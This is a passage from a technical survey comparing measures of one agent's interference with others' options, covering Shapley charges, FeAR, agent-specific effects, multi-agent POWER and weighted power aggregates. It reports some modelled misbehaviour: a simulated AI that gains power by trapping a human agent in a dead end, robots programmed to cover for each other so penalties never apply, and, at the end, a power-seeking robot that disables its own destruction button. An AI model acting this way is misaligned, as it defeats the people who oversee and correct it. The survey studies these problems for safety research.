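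The other objection concerns agents who were facing disaster anyway. Suppose a fire is about to close every room in the hub for good. The acting agent puts it out, then locks rooms 1 to 3. The affected agent's average attainable utility is now 0.2. It would have been 0 without the acting agent, so by that baseline the affected agent has only gained. If the default is instead to put out the fire and leave, the average would have been 0.8, and the affected agent has lost three rooms. Turner's time limit excludes disasters that are years away, but no time limit would exclude a fire that is already burning.

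Richens and colleagues offer a partial answer for cases where another person would cause the disaster. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, the ordinary comparison shows no harm, because Bob would have lost them anyway. They suggest holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve stole nothing, so in this comparison Bob would still have his clubs without Alice's theft, and Alice has harmed him directly. The same step makes an agent responsible for taking the factory key just before a thief would have.

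But holding the other person's behaviour fixed isn't always right. In another example, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Alice shoots because of what Eve would otherwise do, so leaving Eve out of the comparison gives the wrong answer. Yet this case has the same causal structure as one where Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing $2, and many people want to say that Alice harmed Bob in that case. The causal model alone therefore can't determine which comparison to use.

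## Choosing the baseline when several agents act at once

When two agents act in the same step, the baseline "A1 does nothing" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what A2 does. One can keep A2's actual action, assume that A2 also does nothing, or predict how A2 would have responded. Each choice is reasonable in some cases, but they often give different answers about who interfered.

### Two doors and one door

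Two invented examples show how far the results can differ. In both, agents A1 and A2 act, and they affect agent B, whose attainable utility is 1 if it can leave a building and 0 if it can't. In the first, the building has two doors, and A1 and A2 each lock one. In the second, the building has one door with two bolts, and A1 and A2 each close one bolt. B can't leave in either case, so its loss is 1.

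An agent's *charge* is the part of this loss that a measure attributes to that agent. Suppose we calculate each agent's charge by holding the other's action fixed. With two doors, B could have left if A1 had done nothing, so A1's charge is 1. A2's charge is also 1, so the charges add up to twice the loss. With one door, either agent's bolt alone would have kept B inside, so both charges are 0.

The results reverse if we assume the other acting agent did nothing. Locking one of two doors would then leave B a way out, while closing one bolt would be enough to keep B inside.

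| How the charge treats the other acting agent | Two doors | One door |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its action fixed | 1 each | 0 each |
| Assumes it did nothing | 0 each | 1 each |
| Averages over both (Shapley value) | ½ each | ½ each |

Interference is *joint* if the loss requires both agents' actions, as with the two doors, and *overdetermined* if either agent's actions alone would have caused it, as with the two bolts.

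Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divide a joint result among the members of a group. Let L(S) be B's loss when the agents in a group S act as they did and all other acting agents do nothing. Imagine adding the acting agents one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average increase in the loss when that agent joins:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (L(S ∪ {i}) − L(S))

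The sum runs over all groups S that don't contain agent i, and n is the number of acting agents. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S join before i. With two doors, the agent that joins first adds nothing and the other adds 1. With one door, the agent that joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each agent is equally likely to join first, so each agent's charge is ½ in both examples.

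Shapley values always add up to the total loss, and an agent that never makes a difference gets 0. But the charges are equal in both cases even though, with two doors, B can leave as soon as either agent stops, while with one door both have to stop. The charges also shrink as more agents take part. If ten agents each closed a bolt on the same door, each would be charged only 0.1, so even a small reward for closing a bolt could outweigh the charge. An exact calculation for n agents needs the loss for 2ⁿ groups, about a million for 20 agents.

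### Counting the moves that others leave open

In traffic, everyone acts at once and nobody can opt out, since even a car that stops on a motorway affects the cars behind it. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares each agent's move with a *move de rigueur*, the move a norm prescribes in that situation. This is a normative default, like a doctor's guidelines, but the norm has to cover all the agents consistently, so that nobody collides if everyone follows it.

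Their measure, FeAR, counts how many moves agent j could make without a collision:

FeAR(i, j) = (moves open to j if i had followed the norm − moves open to j) / (moves open to j if i had followed the norm)

The other agents keep their actual moves in both counts. A positive score means agent i was assertive towards j, and a negative score means it was courteous. If i follows the norm, its score is 0. Dividing by the number of moves j would have had adjusts for surroundings that restrict j anyway, such as a dead end.

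The choice of norm can change whether an action counts as assertive or courteous. In one example, two agents share a lane on a grid, and the agent behind takes one step towards the agent in front, leaving the agent in front with five possible moves. If the norm is to stand still, the agent in front would have had six moves, so the score is 1/6 and the step counts as assertive. If the norm is to move two cells forward, the agent in front would have had four moves, so the score is −1/4 and the same step counts as courteous.

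Because the measure holds other agents' moves fixed, a third agent can also change the score. In an intersection example, agent 2 is caught between agents 1 and 3. Agent 1's score towards agent 2 falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when agent 3 stops instead of driving on, even though agent 1 makes the same move in both cases. George and colleagues intend this, since they want the measure to reflect how agents' moves combine. But an agent therefore can't know its own score without knowing what all the others will do.

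In the two-bolt example, FeAR fails in the same way as any charge that holds the other agent's action fixed. B can only stay where it is, and that would still be true if just one of the acting agents left its bolt open, so both agents score 0. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, call this a causal responsibility gap, meaning that the group is responsible for the loss but no individual is. They extend the measure to a group by replacing all its members' moves at once. If both agents leave their bolts open, B can stay or go, so the group's score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

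Blaming every member of every such group would include too many agents, so the method is to find the smallest groups that make a difference. An agent has *solo* influence if its own score is positive. Agents have *coupled* influence if each scores 0 alone but the group has a positive score, as with the two bolts. An agent has *mediated* influence if removing it matters only once another agent is also removed. Suppose two robots stand one behind the other in a corridor that B wants to walk down. Removing only the farther robot gives B no new moves. Removing only the nearer one gives B some, and removing both gives B more. The nearer robot has solo influence, and the farther one has mediated influence.

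An algorithm uses these distinctions to sort agents into tiers. It first looks for single agents that reduce the affected agent's moves, then for pairs, then for larger groups. The agents it finds make up the first tier. It then replaces all their moves with the prescribed ones and searches again among the remaining agents. In the corridor, the nearer robot is in the first tier and the other is in the second.

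In a simulation of a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians, the robot was assertive towards three of them according to the individual scores and towards all seven according to the group scores. George and colleagues also simulated 750 cases with eight agents each. Group scores revealed the most additional influence when all the agents cut aggressively across an intersection, and less when the other agents were further from the affected agent. Individual scores are therefore most likely to miss interference in crowds.

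The tiers rank agents but don't set the size of each agent's penalty. George and colleagues suggest Shapley values for that, and in the robot scene the two methods ranked the agents almost identically. Both methods rely on a count that treats all moves as equally valuable, so losing the only move that leads to an exit counts the same as losing any other. George and colleagues also used standing still as the norm throughout these simulations, so a robot parked in a doorway scores 0.

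The 2023 measure covers only a single moment on a grid. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends it to continuous movement and proposes using it to guide an agent's decisions as well as to assess them afterwards.

### Fixed actions and fixed policies

Suppose the door has one bolt. A1 can close it, and one step later A2 checks it and closes it only if A1 hasn't. A1 closes the bolt, so A2 does nothing and B can't leave.

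If we hold A2's action fixed, A1's charge is 1, because B could have left if neither agent had touched the bolt. If we let A2 respond, A1's charge is 0, because A2 would have closed the bolt instead. A2's charge is 0 either way, because A1's action would have kept B inside whatever A2 did. So when we let the other agent respond, both charges are 0, even though B can no longer leave.

In reinforcement learning, holding another agent's policy fixed still lets that agent respond, since A2's action changes while its policy stays the same. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) holds policies fixed in this sense and defines an agent's *marginal inefficiency* as how much the group's return would have risen if that agent had followed its best policy while the others kept theirs. If the group's return is B's attainable utility, A1's marginal inefficiency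 in the backup example is 0.

Shapley values also depend on whether they are applied to actions or policies. Applied to actions, they give A1 the whole charge because A2 did nothing. Applied to policies, they give each agent ½ because either policy alone would have kept B inside. Charging A2 for a bolt it never touched is reasonable if its policy was a standing threat, but less so if A2 is a night porter whose job is to check that the door is shut.

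Letting A2 respond correctly predicts what A1 can change, since B would have stayed inside even if A1 had behaved perfectly, but it is easy to exploit as a rule for penalties. A company with two robots could programme each to take over the other's blocking whenever the other stopped, and neither would ever be penalised. Treating the two robots as a single agent would prevent this, but someone would have to know that the same company controls both.

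Recent methods differ on how long they hold other agents' actions fixed. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of cooperating agents and rewards each agent for actions that affect its teammates. It estimates these effects by comparing the agent's actual action with several alternatives in a learned model of the world. The other agents keep their actual actions in the first step, and then every agent follows its current policy. In the backup example, A1's choice would therefore affect B for one step, until A2 closed the bolt.

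The score measures how much the teammates' predicted states differ between the agent's actual action and the alternatives, as a weighted average over several future steps. This difference is as large for harmful effects as for helpful ones, so Yu and colleagues multiply it by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team did better than expected. They report that final performance improved on leading earlier methods by an average of 26.9% in simple particle worlds and 10.1% in StarCraft battles. These results concern teamwork. If used as a test for interference, the score would leave out effects on anyone outside the team, and the multiplier could reward an agent for disrupting one teammate when the team benefited.

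In *MACIE*, Weinberg (2025) has one agent follow a baseline policy for the whole episode while the others respond. The baseline may be random, inactive or an earlier version of the agent. A causal model learned from recorded episodes predicts how the others would have reacted. The agent's effect is the actual outcome minus the average predicted one. The prediction is limited by what happened in the recorded episodes. If A1 closed the bolt in all of them, the model could not learn from them that A2 was ready to close it.

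Weinberg also calculates a synergy score for each pair of agents by subtracting their two individual effects from their joint effect. With B's loss as the outcome, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the two doors and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the two bolts. Unlike Shapley values, this score therefore distinguishes joint from overdetermined interference. But Weinberg interprets a negative score as redundancy and a positive one as complementarity, which is backwards in these examples. The bolts are redundant because either would have been enough, whereas the locks on the two doors only work together.

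### Effects that pass through other agents

An agent can also interfere through others, as when it bribes a caretaker to lock a room. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, propose a way to measure the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' responses. In their main example, an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI suggests treatment C and the patient does badly, but would have recovered if the AI had suggested treatment E. That could be because E is the better treatment, or because suggesting E would have led the clinician to override it with another treatment.

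The calculation uses three versions of events:

1. The AI suggests E, and everyone then acts as they naturally would. This gives the clinician's responses to E.
2. The AI suggests C, as it really did. This gives the AI's own later actions.
3. The AI suggests C and repeats its later actions from version 2, but the clinician acts as in version 1.

The *clinician-specific effect* of suggesting E is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2. The AI does the same things in both, so any difference comes from the clinician.

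An older method, path-specific effects, uses only two versions of events. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a case where it fails, in which the clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. The AI's choice can still affect the clinician by changing the patient's condition, but the simplest path-specific measure blocks that route and always gives 0. An obvious repair can wrongly give a nonzero effect through a clinician who never overrides the AI.

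In the backup bolt example, the agent-specific effect depends on which agent acted. Suppose A1 leaves the bolt open and A2 closes it. If A1 had closed it, A2 would have done nothing. So in version 3, neither agent closes the bolt, and B can leave. The effect on B's attainable utility that passes through A2 is 1, although the total effect of A1's choice is 0, because B would have stayed inside either way.

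Suppose A1 closes the bolt and A2 does nothing, but A2 would have closed it if A1 had left it open. In version 3, both agents close the bolt, B still can't leave, and the effect through A2 is 0. This is another case of overdetermination, and the measure doesn't capture A2's readiness to block B because A1's action already keeps B inside.

Data on what agents did and what followed are not enough in general to calculate these effects, because the calculation also depends on what the clinician would have done in this case. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the data are sufficient under a further assumption, noise monotonicity. It requires that each variable's possible values can be ranked so that a higher draw of the hidden chance factor never leads to a lower-ranked value. In a test where they knew the true effects, small errors in the agents' estimated policies had little effect on the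 estimates, but assuming the wrong ranking could make them much worse.

They then simulated the sepsis case with eight possible treatments. For each run where treatment failed, they searched for single actions by the AI or the clinician that would probably have led to success. They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. Even when trust was fairly high, close to 40% of these AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, on a scale where 1 means certain success. Much of the apparent effect of the AI's choice therefore came from the clinician's reaction to it.

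When applied to interference, the method can measure how much of B's loss came through the caretaker's response to the bribe, but it doesn't determine whether the agent that paid the bribe should be held responsible for that part. One might treat a bribe differently from a true remark that led the caretaker to lock the room, even if the caretaker's response causes B the same loss in both cases.

### Influence without a baseline action

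Some measures avoid choosing a harmless action. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare the best and worst that agent i could do for agent j at a given moment:

U(s, a) = max Qⱼ(s, a) − min Qⱼ(s, a)

The maximum and minimum run over agent i's possible actions. The other agents' actions stay fixed for that step, and all agents then follow their usual policies. Qⱼ is agent j's expected long-run return relative to its average. The *total impact measurement* is the average of U over the states and joint actions that occur under the agents' policies. The related *state impact measurement* describes influence in a particular state.

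The total impact is 0 only if nothing agent i does ever affects agent j's return. The error in the impact is at most twice the largest error in the estimate of Qⱼ. Pieroth and colleagues also prove that a simple running average of U converges if the estimates of Qⱼ do. Each agent can calculate it by observing the others' actions, without a central controller.

Suppose A1 and A2 decide again at each step whether to lock, and each locks with probability 0.9. With two doors, A1 can affect B only when A2 has locked the other door, so A1's total impact is 0.9. With one door, A1 can affect B only when A2 has left its own bolt open, so A1's total impact is 0.1. Overdetermination therefore reduces the measure here too.

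A1's own behaviour doesn't affect either number, so its total impact on B would be the same even if it almost never locked anything. The measure can identify which agents could interfere with B, but not which of them do.

In an informal post on the forum LessWrong, midco instead compares an action with the agent's own expected behaviour. The IMPACT of an action on some outcome is

E[outcome | the action and what the agent knew] − E[outcome | what the agent knew]

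Conditioning on what the agent knew prevents an action from getting credit for an outcome it didn't affect. In one of midco's examples, a referee tosses a coin, all the players shout the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. Players who shout "heads" always win, but the shout's IMPACT is 0 because the coin had already determined both the shout and the win.

IMPACT can also be 0 for every player even when their actions together fully determine the result. If several players each toss a coin and win when the number of heads is odd, no single toss changes the expected result.

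Suppose A1 and A2 each lock with probability 1/2, independently. With one door, the probability that B can leave is 1/4, and it falls to 0 if A1 closes its bolt. With two doors, the probability is 3/4, and it falls to 1/2 if A1 locks its door. The IMPACT of A1's action is −1/4 in both cases.

If both agents lock, their IMPACTs add up to −1/2, but B's prospects actually change by −1/4 with one door and −3/4 with two. IMPACT therefore does not divide up the loss as Shapley values do. Shapley values calculated from the same probabilities are −1/8 each with one door and −3/8 each with two, which add up to the actual changes. In a later comment, midco suspected that IMPACT and Shapley values were analogous but did not prove it. In this example, IMPACT equals the change an agent makes when it joins first, whereas the Shapley value averages the change over every position in the joining order.

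The main result of the post is a limit on how much IMPACT all the variables can have together:

Σ variance(IMPACTᵢ) ≤ variance(outcome)

With one door, the two agents' variances add up to 1/8, and the outcome's variance is 3/16. The limit means that many agents can't all have a large IMPACT on the same outcome. midco hoped to connect this to the scarcity of power.

Using an agent's expected behaviour as the baseline leaves out the effects of its habits. If A1 is certain to lock the door every day, learning that it has done so changes nobody's expectations, so its IMPACT is 0.

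### Blame for side effects that agents cause together

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) divide a joint penalty among robots that are harmless on their own. In one simulation, warehouse robots carry shelves through narrow corridors. One robot with a large shelf causes little trouble, but several in the same corridor get in the way of human workers.

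Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty R(s) for each situation s, and an algorithm called RECON divides it up. For each robot, RECON looks at the situations that differ only in something the robot controls and that affects the penalty, such as the size of its shelf. It finds the lowest penalty R_min that the robot could have brought about in this way while everything else stayed the same. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the robot's blame is

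blameᵢ = R(s) · bᵢ / Σ b, where bᵢ = ½ · (R_max + R(s) − R_min)

R_max is the highest joint penalty possible in any situation. The robots then plan again and minimize their blame as a second priority, after their tasks.

With two doors or two bolts and a joint penalty of 1, this formula gives A1 and A2 a blame of ½ each, the same as their Shapley values. If there is also a third agent, A3, that can't affect the doors, its Shapley value is 0, but the formula still gives it some blame because R_max is part of every agent's bᵢ. With two doors, A3's blame is 0.2. With two bolts, no agent can lower the penalty alone, so A3 receives 1/3, the same as each agent that closed a bolt.

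The simulations avoid the worst of this problem because their penalty rises with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so one of those robots can always reduce it by changing its behaviour. But the eleventh robot in a corridor adds much less to the penalty than the second.

RECON and two extended versions of it reduced side effects more than the other methods in all three simulated settings. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested one extended version on two real robots, using a map where the robots could not avoid every side effect. The robots spent 10% of their time in situations with side effects, compared with 40% when they considered only their tasks. The figure was 47% with a version of the reward from *Be Considerate* adapted for agents that act simultaneously. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the joint penalty, which is smaller when there are few robots and so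 made each robot less cautious.

### When every baseline depends on the other agents

So far, we have treated the other agents' policies as fixed. If every agent is penalised for interference, the other agents also choose their policies in response to penalties. A1's penalty depends on what A2 does, A2's behaviour depends on its own penalty, and that penalty depends on what A1 does. There may be several combinations of policies in which each agent does the best it can given the others' policies, and some of these combinations leave B worse off.

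Suppose that, in the examples with two doors and two bolts, locking is worth 0.3 to each acting agent and each agent's full charge is subtracted from its payoff. The table lists the outcomes in which neither agent could gain by changing only its own choice, excluding those where agents choose at random.

| How the charge treats the other agent | Two doors | One door |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its action fixed | One agent locks | Both lock, or neither does |
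| Assumes it did nothing | Both lock | Neither locks |
| Shapley value | One agent locks | Neither locks |

B can leave unless both agents lock. If there is one door and each agent treats the other's action as fixed, it is stable for both to lock. Once A2 has closed its bolt, A1 can close the other without a charge and gain 0.3, and the same is true for A2 once A1 has closed its bolt. Each agent is right about its own effect, because neither could free B by acting alone. It is also stable for neither to lock, since the first agent to close a bolt would be charged 1, but A1 and A2 each earn more when both lock.

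Penalizing each agent for the whole joint loss doesn't rule out the bad outcome. Once A2 has closed its bolt, A1's penalty is 1 whatever it does, so it may as well take the 0.3.

Assuming that the other agent does nothing removes the circularity, because A1's penalty no longer depends on A2's policy. This works with one door, but with two doors each agent locks one without a penalty, and B can't leave.

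Shapley values give acceptable results in both examples, but only because there are so few agents. With four agents and four bolts on one door, each agent is penalized 1/4 if all four close their bolts. This is less than the 0.3 each gains, so keeping B inside is again stable. A heavier penalty would prevent this, but the weight required grows with the number of agents.

Even when every stable outcome is good for B, learning agents may not settle on one. Suppose there are two doors, each agent's baseline holds the other's action fixed, and both agents start by locking. Each has a charge of 1, so both stop. Each then sees that the other door is open and that locking its own would add no charge, so both lock again. If they always update at the same time, they can alternate forever. Updating one at a time solves this, because the first agent to stop leaves the other free to keep its door locked.

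A norm like the move de rigueur only partly removes the circularity. It specifies what A1 should have done, but FeAR still uses A2's actual move, which may depend on what A2 expects from A1. If the norm also determined A2's move in the comparison, the interference charged to A1 would no longer depend on A2's policy. With "leave doors open" as the norm, this is the same as assuming that A2 does nothing, so it would again fail with two doors. A more detailed norm, such as "A1 may lock the north door, and A2 must leave the south door open", would handle the two-door case, but someone would have to work out in advance which combinations of actions are harmful, which is much of what the measure was supposed to do.

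Experiments that train several agents, each with a penalty for the options it takes from others, are hard to find. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained one agent among others whose policies were fixed. Rustagi and Saisubramanian come closer because all their robots can be penalized at once. In the warehouse, the robots are penalized for getting in people's way. But the penalty measures joint side effects rather than lost options, and the robots plan with known models of their tasks instead of learning by trial and error. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also cite an earlier method by Choudhury and others that combines Q-learning with coordination between agents to reduce joint side effects, but they consider it impractical for large problems.

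Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge part of the circularity. RECON calculates blame from the robots' original policies, so side effects may persist after the robots change their behaviour. Repeating the procedure after each change would take too much computation. Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead train a model to predict blame in situations the robots have not met, which considerably reduced side effects in their simulations.

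The robots always start from policies that ignore side effects. For the two bolts, this would mean starting with both closed. If each agent's penalty were calculated with the other agent's action held fixed, neither agent would have a reason to open its own bolt.

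## When options conflict: weighting agents and enforcing the limit

Two delivery robots, A1 and A2, share a charging station with a single socket, so either can charge now if the other stays away. If A1 plugs in, A2's attainable utility for charging now falls from 1 to 0, so A1 has obstructed that goal. A2 would obstruct A1 in the same way by plugging in. A rule that forbids each robot from making any of the other's goals harder to reach therefore leaves the socket empty, because both robots keep the option of charging but neither may use it.

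The factory key was an easier case because the first agent could make its box and then put the key back, whereas no agent can give back an hour it has used at the socket. Buying the last loaf in a shop or booking the only meeting room also takes an option from someone else, so strict non-interference forbids many ordinary actions.

Permitting small losses helps if the robots can take turns. If A2 can charge an hour later and the discount factor is 0.9 per hour, its attainable utility falls only to 0.9. A margin of 10% allows this, but the 2% margin that Turner and his critic discussed doesn't. A timetable works better. If A1 has the even hours and A2 the odd ones, and the baseline is that everyone keeps to the timetable, A1 takes nothing from A2 by charging at noon. But the timetable determines who has interfered with whom, and someone has to draw it up before anyone can apply the measure.

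### Scarcity of power in games with several players

How far one agent's gain in ability has to be another's loss depends on the game they are playing. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 post from a project that Turner supervised, proved a result for one class of games. Each player privately draws a goal, and then all the players choose their actions at once. A player's POWER (in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word) is the best expected reward it could get against the others' actual strategies, averaged over the goals it might have:

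POWERᵢ = E[max over i's actions of i's expected reward, with the others' strategies fixed]

This is average attainable utility with the other agents' policies held fixed. If the players' rewards always add up to the same constant c, then

Σ POWERᵢ ≥ c

and the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. A player's best reply earns at least as much as the strategy it really follows, and the rewards from the real strategies add up to c.

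In chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, c is 0. Perfect play beats a beginner, so two beginners each have a POWER of 1, and the sum is 2. If both play perfectly, the sum is 0. Total POWER tends to shrink as players improve, because they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit. This is awkward for a measure of interference based on attainable utility, because a beginner who takes chess lessons lowers the attainable utility of future opponents, and few people would call that interference.

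The theorem doesn't cover the charging station, because the rewards add up to 1 if one robot charges and to 0 if the socket stays empty. The pattern is still similar. Suppose the socket jams if both robots try to use it. While both stay away, each could charge, so their POWER adds up to 2. Once A1 plugs in, A1 has 1 and A2 has 0. Many other conflicts over resources also fall outside the theorem. *Zero sum is a misnomer* points out that payoffs in game theory are utilities, so a transfer that leaves the total amount of a resource unchanged can still change total utility.

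Stavrianos suspected but did not prove that when all players receive the same reward, every player can have as much POWER as if the others did what it wanted. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up, describes the result for these games as partial and proposes that scarcity depends more generally on how well the players' goals agree. Stavrianos's suspicion can't be right for every set of strategies. Suppose two players each get 1 if both pull a red lever, 0.5 if both pull a blue one, and 0 otherwise. If both pull the blue lever, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 0.5 rather than 1.

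POWER also takes the other players' strategies as given, which leaves out the advantage of committing first. In the comments on Stavrianos's post, Turner gave the example of Chicken, where a driver who tears off the steering wheel forces the other driver to swerve. A robot that committed to using the socket whatever happened would similarly force the other robot to give way.

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated a version of POWER for two agents in a 7 × 7 maze. Agent H, representing a human, first learned the best policy for each of many random reward functions. Agent A, representing a powerful AI, then learned its own best policies while H's stayed fixed. Their rewards were statistically independent, but positions that gave one agent high POWER tended to give the other low POWER. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all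 joint positions.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell brought the interests of short-sighted agents slightly closer together, because both lost POWER by standing next to each other. It pushed the interests of far-sighted agents further apart. A's POWER was highest where it could keep H trapped in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

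These experiments show that agents can conflict without any hostile goal, but the setup encourages conflict. Each random reward depends on where both agents are, so A usually earns more when H is in some positions than in others. This probably explains why their interests conflicted even when they could walk through each other. H also never learned to respond to A. If two robots were rewarded only for their own positions and could pass each other freely, their interests would not conflict.

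### Weighing one agent's loss against another's

Where some loss is unavoidable, a definition has to say which losses matter most. A weighted sum, such as the one that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues build from caring coefficients, lets a gain to one agent make up for a loss to another. A worst-off rule looks only at the agent with the fewest options. Heitzig and Potham propose an aggregate that lies between the two:

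P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

The sum runs over all the people concerned, I is each person's individual power in bits, and ξ is a positive number that sets how much inequality counts. With ξ = 1, the term for someone who can attain any of n goals with certainty is 1/n, which makes examples easy to work out.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each attain four goals. An assistant can leave things as they are, or make a mild or drastic change that helps Ben but harms Ann.

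| Outcome | Ann's goals | Ben's goals | Sum of bits | Bits of the worst-off | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mild change | 3 | 8 | 4.58 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| Drastic change | 2 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 0.91 |

Each rule picks a different outcome. The sum is highest after the drastic change, the worst-off person has the most if the assistant changes nothing, and P is highest after the mild change. Under P, Ben needs more than six goals to outweigh Ann's loss of one, because 1/3 + 1/6 equals the original 1/4 + 1/4. Once Ann has lost two goals, her term alone is 1/2, which equals the original total, so no number of goals for Ben can make up for her loss.

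Heitzig and Potham require this in an axiom they call *limited trade-off*. For two equally powerful people, some losses to one must be too large for any gain to the other to outweigh. Under another axiom, *disempowerment focus*, adding a person with unlimited power must not change the aggregate. A person's term therefore has to approach zero as their power grows, so each further gain counts for less. Together with other conditions, such as treating everyone alike, these axioms lead to the formula for P. The same formula follows if one replaces limited trade-off with the requirement that the aggregate rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one.

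The value of ξ determines how many people must gain to outweigh one person's loss. If everyone starts with 1 bit, gains to 2^ξ − 1 or fewer others can't make up for one person's loss of that bit, however large those gains are. With ξ = 1, no gain to Ben alone can outweigh Ann's loss, but gains to Ben and one other person can if each of them rises above 2 bits. Ensuring that gains to a million others can't outweigh her loss takes a ξ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham admit that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that individuals have minimal rights.

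A weighted sum of bits has no such limit, because a large enough gain for Ben outweighs any fixed weight on Ann. Measuring attainable utility on a scale from 0 to 1 caps Ben's gain, but the combined gains of a large enough crowd can still outweigh Ann's loss. The worst-off rule protects Ann but can miss large losses to Ben. If Ben has 32 goals and the assistant takes away 28 of them, the worst-off person still has four, so the rule counts no loss, even though P falls from 1.83 to 1.

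P has its own faults as a measure of interference. It barely changes when people with many options lose some of them. If Ann has four goals and Ben has a thousand, halving Ben's lowers P by about 0.006, while halving Ann's lowers it by about 1. P can also increase when options are taken away. Starting from four goals for Ann and 32 for Ben, an assistant that removes 16 of Ben's goals to give Ann a fifth raises P from 1.83 to 1.93. Under non-obstruction, this counts as obstructing Ben 16 times. Even if the transfer is fair, it is hard to describe it as not interfering with Ben.

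The list of people has to stay fixed too. If Ann and Ben have four goals each, their combined P is 1, while Ann alone would have a P of 2. If the sum covered only those present, Ben's departure would therefore look like an improvement. Heitzig and Potham expect similar problems, familiar from population ethics, when the method covers very large groups.

### Penalty, constraint or objective

The same measure can restrain an agent firmly or hardly at all, depending on how the designer uses it. Most of the proposals so far subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. For example, with a weight of 10 on the average loss of 0.2 from locking room 1 in the hub, the agent will lock the room for any reward above 2. A designer can't choose a safe weight without knowing how large the rewards can get.

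*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting the weight during use, raising it after each observed loss and lowering it after safe steps, to keep the long-run rate of losses within a chosen target. This controls how often losses occur, but the permitted losses could all fall on the same person.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives the agent five separate scores, ranked from highest to lowest priority: deference to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and success at its task. Nayebi objects that common training methods merge all norms into one learned reward, which doesn't guarantee that the safety norms will take priority over the task when they conflict.

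The ranking is still a weighted sum, but with large gaps between the weights. If the task score always lies between −B and B, changing an action can improve it by at most 2B. Low impact therefore takes priority over the task whenever

α₄ · (impact) > 2B · α₅

where α₄ and α₅ are the weights on low impact and on the task. With B = 10 and α₄ a hundred times α₅, any impact above 0.2 outweighs the largest possible task reward, but the task can still outbid a smaller one. If the task score had no upper limit, no finite weight would be enough.

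The gap also has to grow with the number of goals. Nayebi's impact score averages over auxiliary measures, so if a designer used it to protect 1,000 of a bystander's goals, the complete loss of one goal would count as only 0.001. With B = 10, protecting that goal would require α₄ to be more than 20,000 times α₅. The bystander's goals would also rank below deference, so the user's approval might override them.

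Even a perfect ranking depends on the baseline. In the 2025 version, the agent compares the expected result of its action with the world as it is now, which would penalize it for changes that other people make in the meantime. Nayebi's 2026 version uses stepwise inaction instead, which fixes this but has known problems, such as not penalizing an agent that leaves a door open when the wind later does damage. Nayebi also shows that in the single-step case, the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned scores and in planning, but this bound does not account for a wrong baseline.

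A hard constraint needs no weights. Heitzig and Potham mention letting a robot pursue another aim provided that long-term human power never falls below its starting level, but they warn that such a rule may be impossible to satisfy. If a fire that the robot can't put out is about to close every room, every action breaks the rule. A limit relative to doing nothing can always be met by doing nothing. At the charging station, however, that is the only action it permits, because no reward can justify breaking a hard constraint, even when A1's battery is empty and A2's wait would be short.

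Heitzig and Potham prefer to make power the robot's objective. They combine P over time into

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ · 2^(−η·P))^ρ]

where the sum runs over future steps, η sets the aversion to power that is uneven over time, and ρ sets the aversion to uncertainty. With η = 1 and ignoring discounting, a P of 1 at two successive steps is better than 0 at one and 2 at the other, although the averages are equal. The robot then chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β·Q), where Q is the long-term power it expects after the action. An action worth one bit less is half as likely if β = 1 and an eighth as likely if β = 3. The choice is deliberately soft, because the world model may be wrong and the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power. The price is that the robot will sometimes choose an action that it expects to disempower people.

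Heitzig and Potham work out how such a robot would behave in simplified models. It asks for confirmation when people make mistakes. If a person errs 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, the robot acts after an order and one confirmation. It makes binding commitments so that people can plan around it. It lets people pause it, unless they would do so too often or depend too heavily on its help. But under most settings it disables a button that would destroy it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help.

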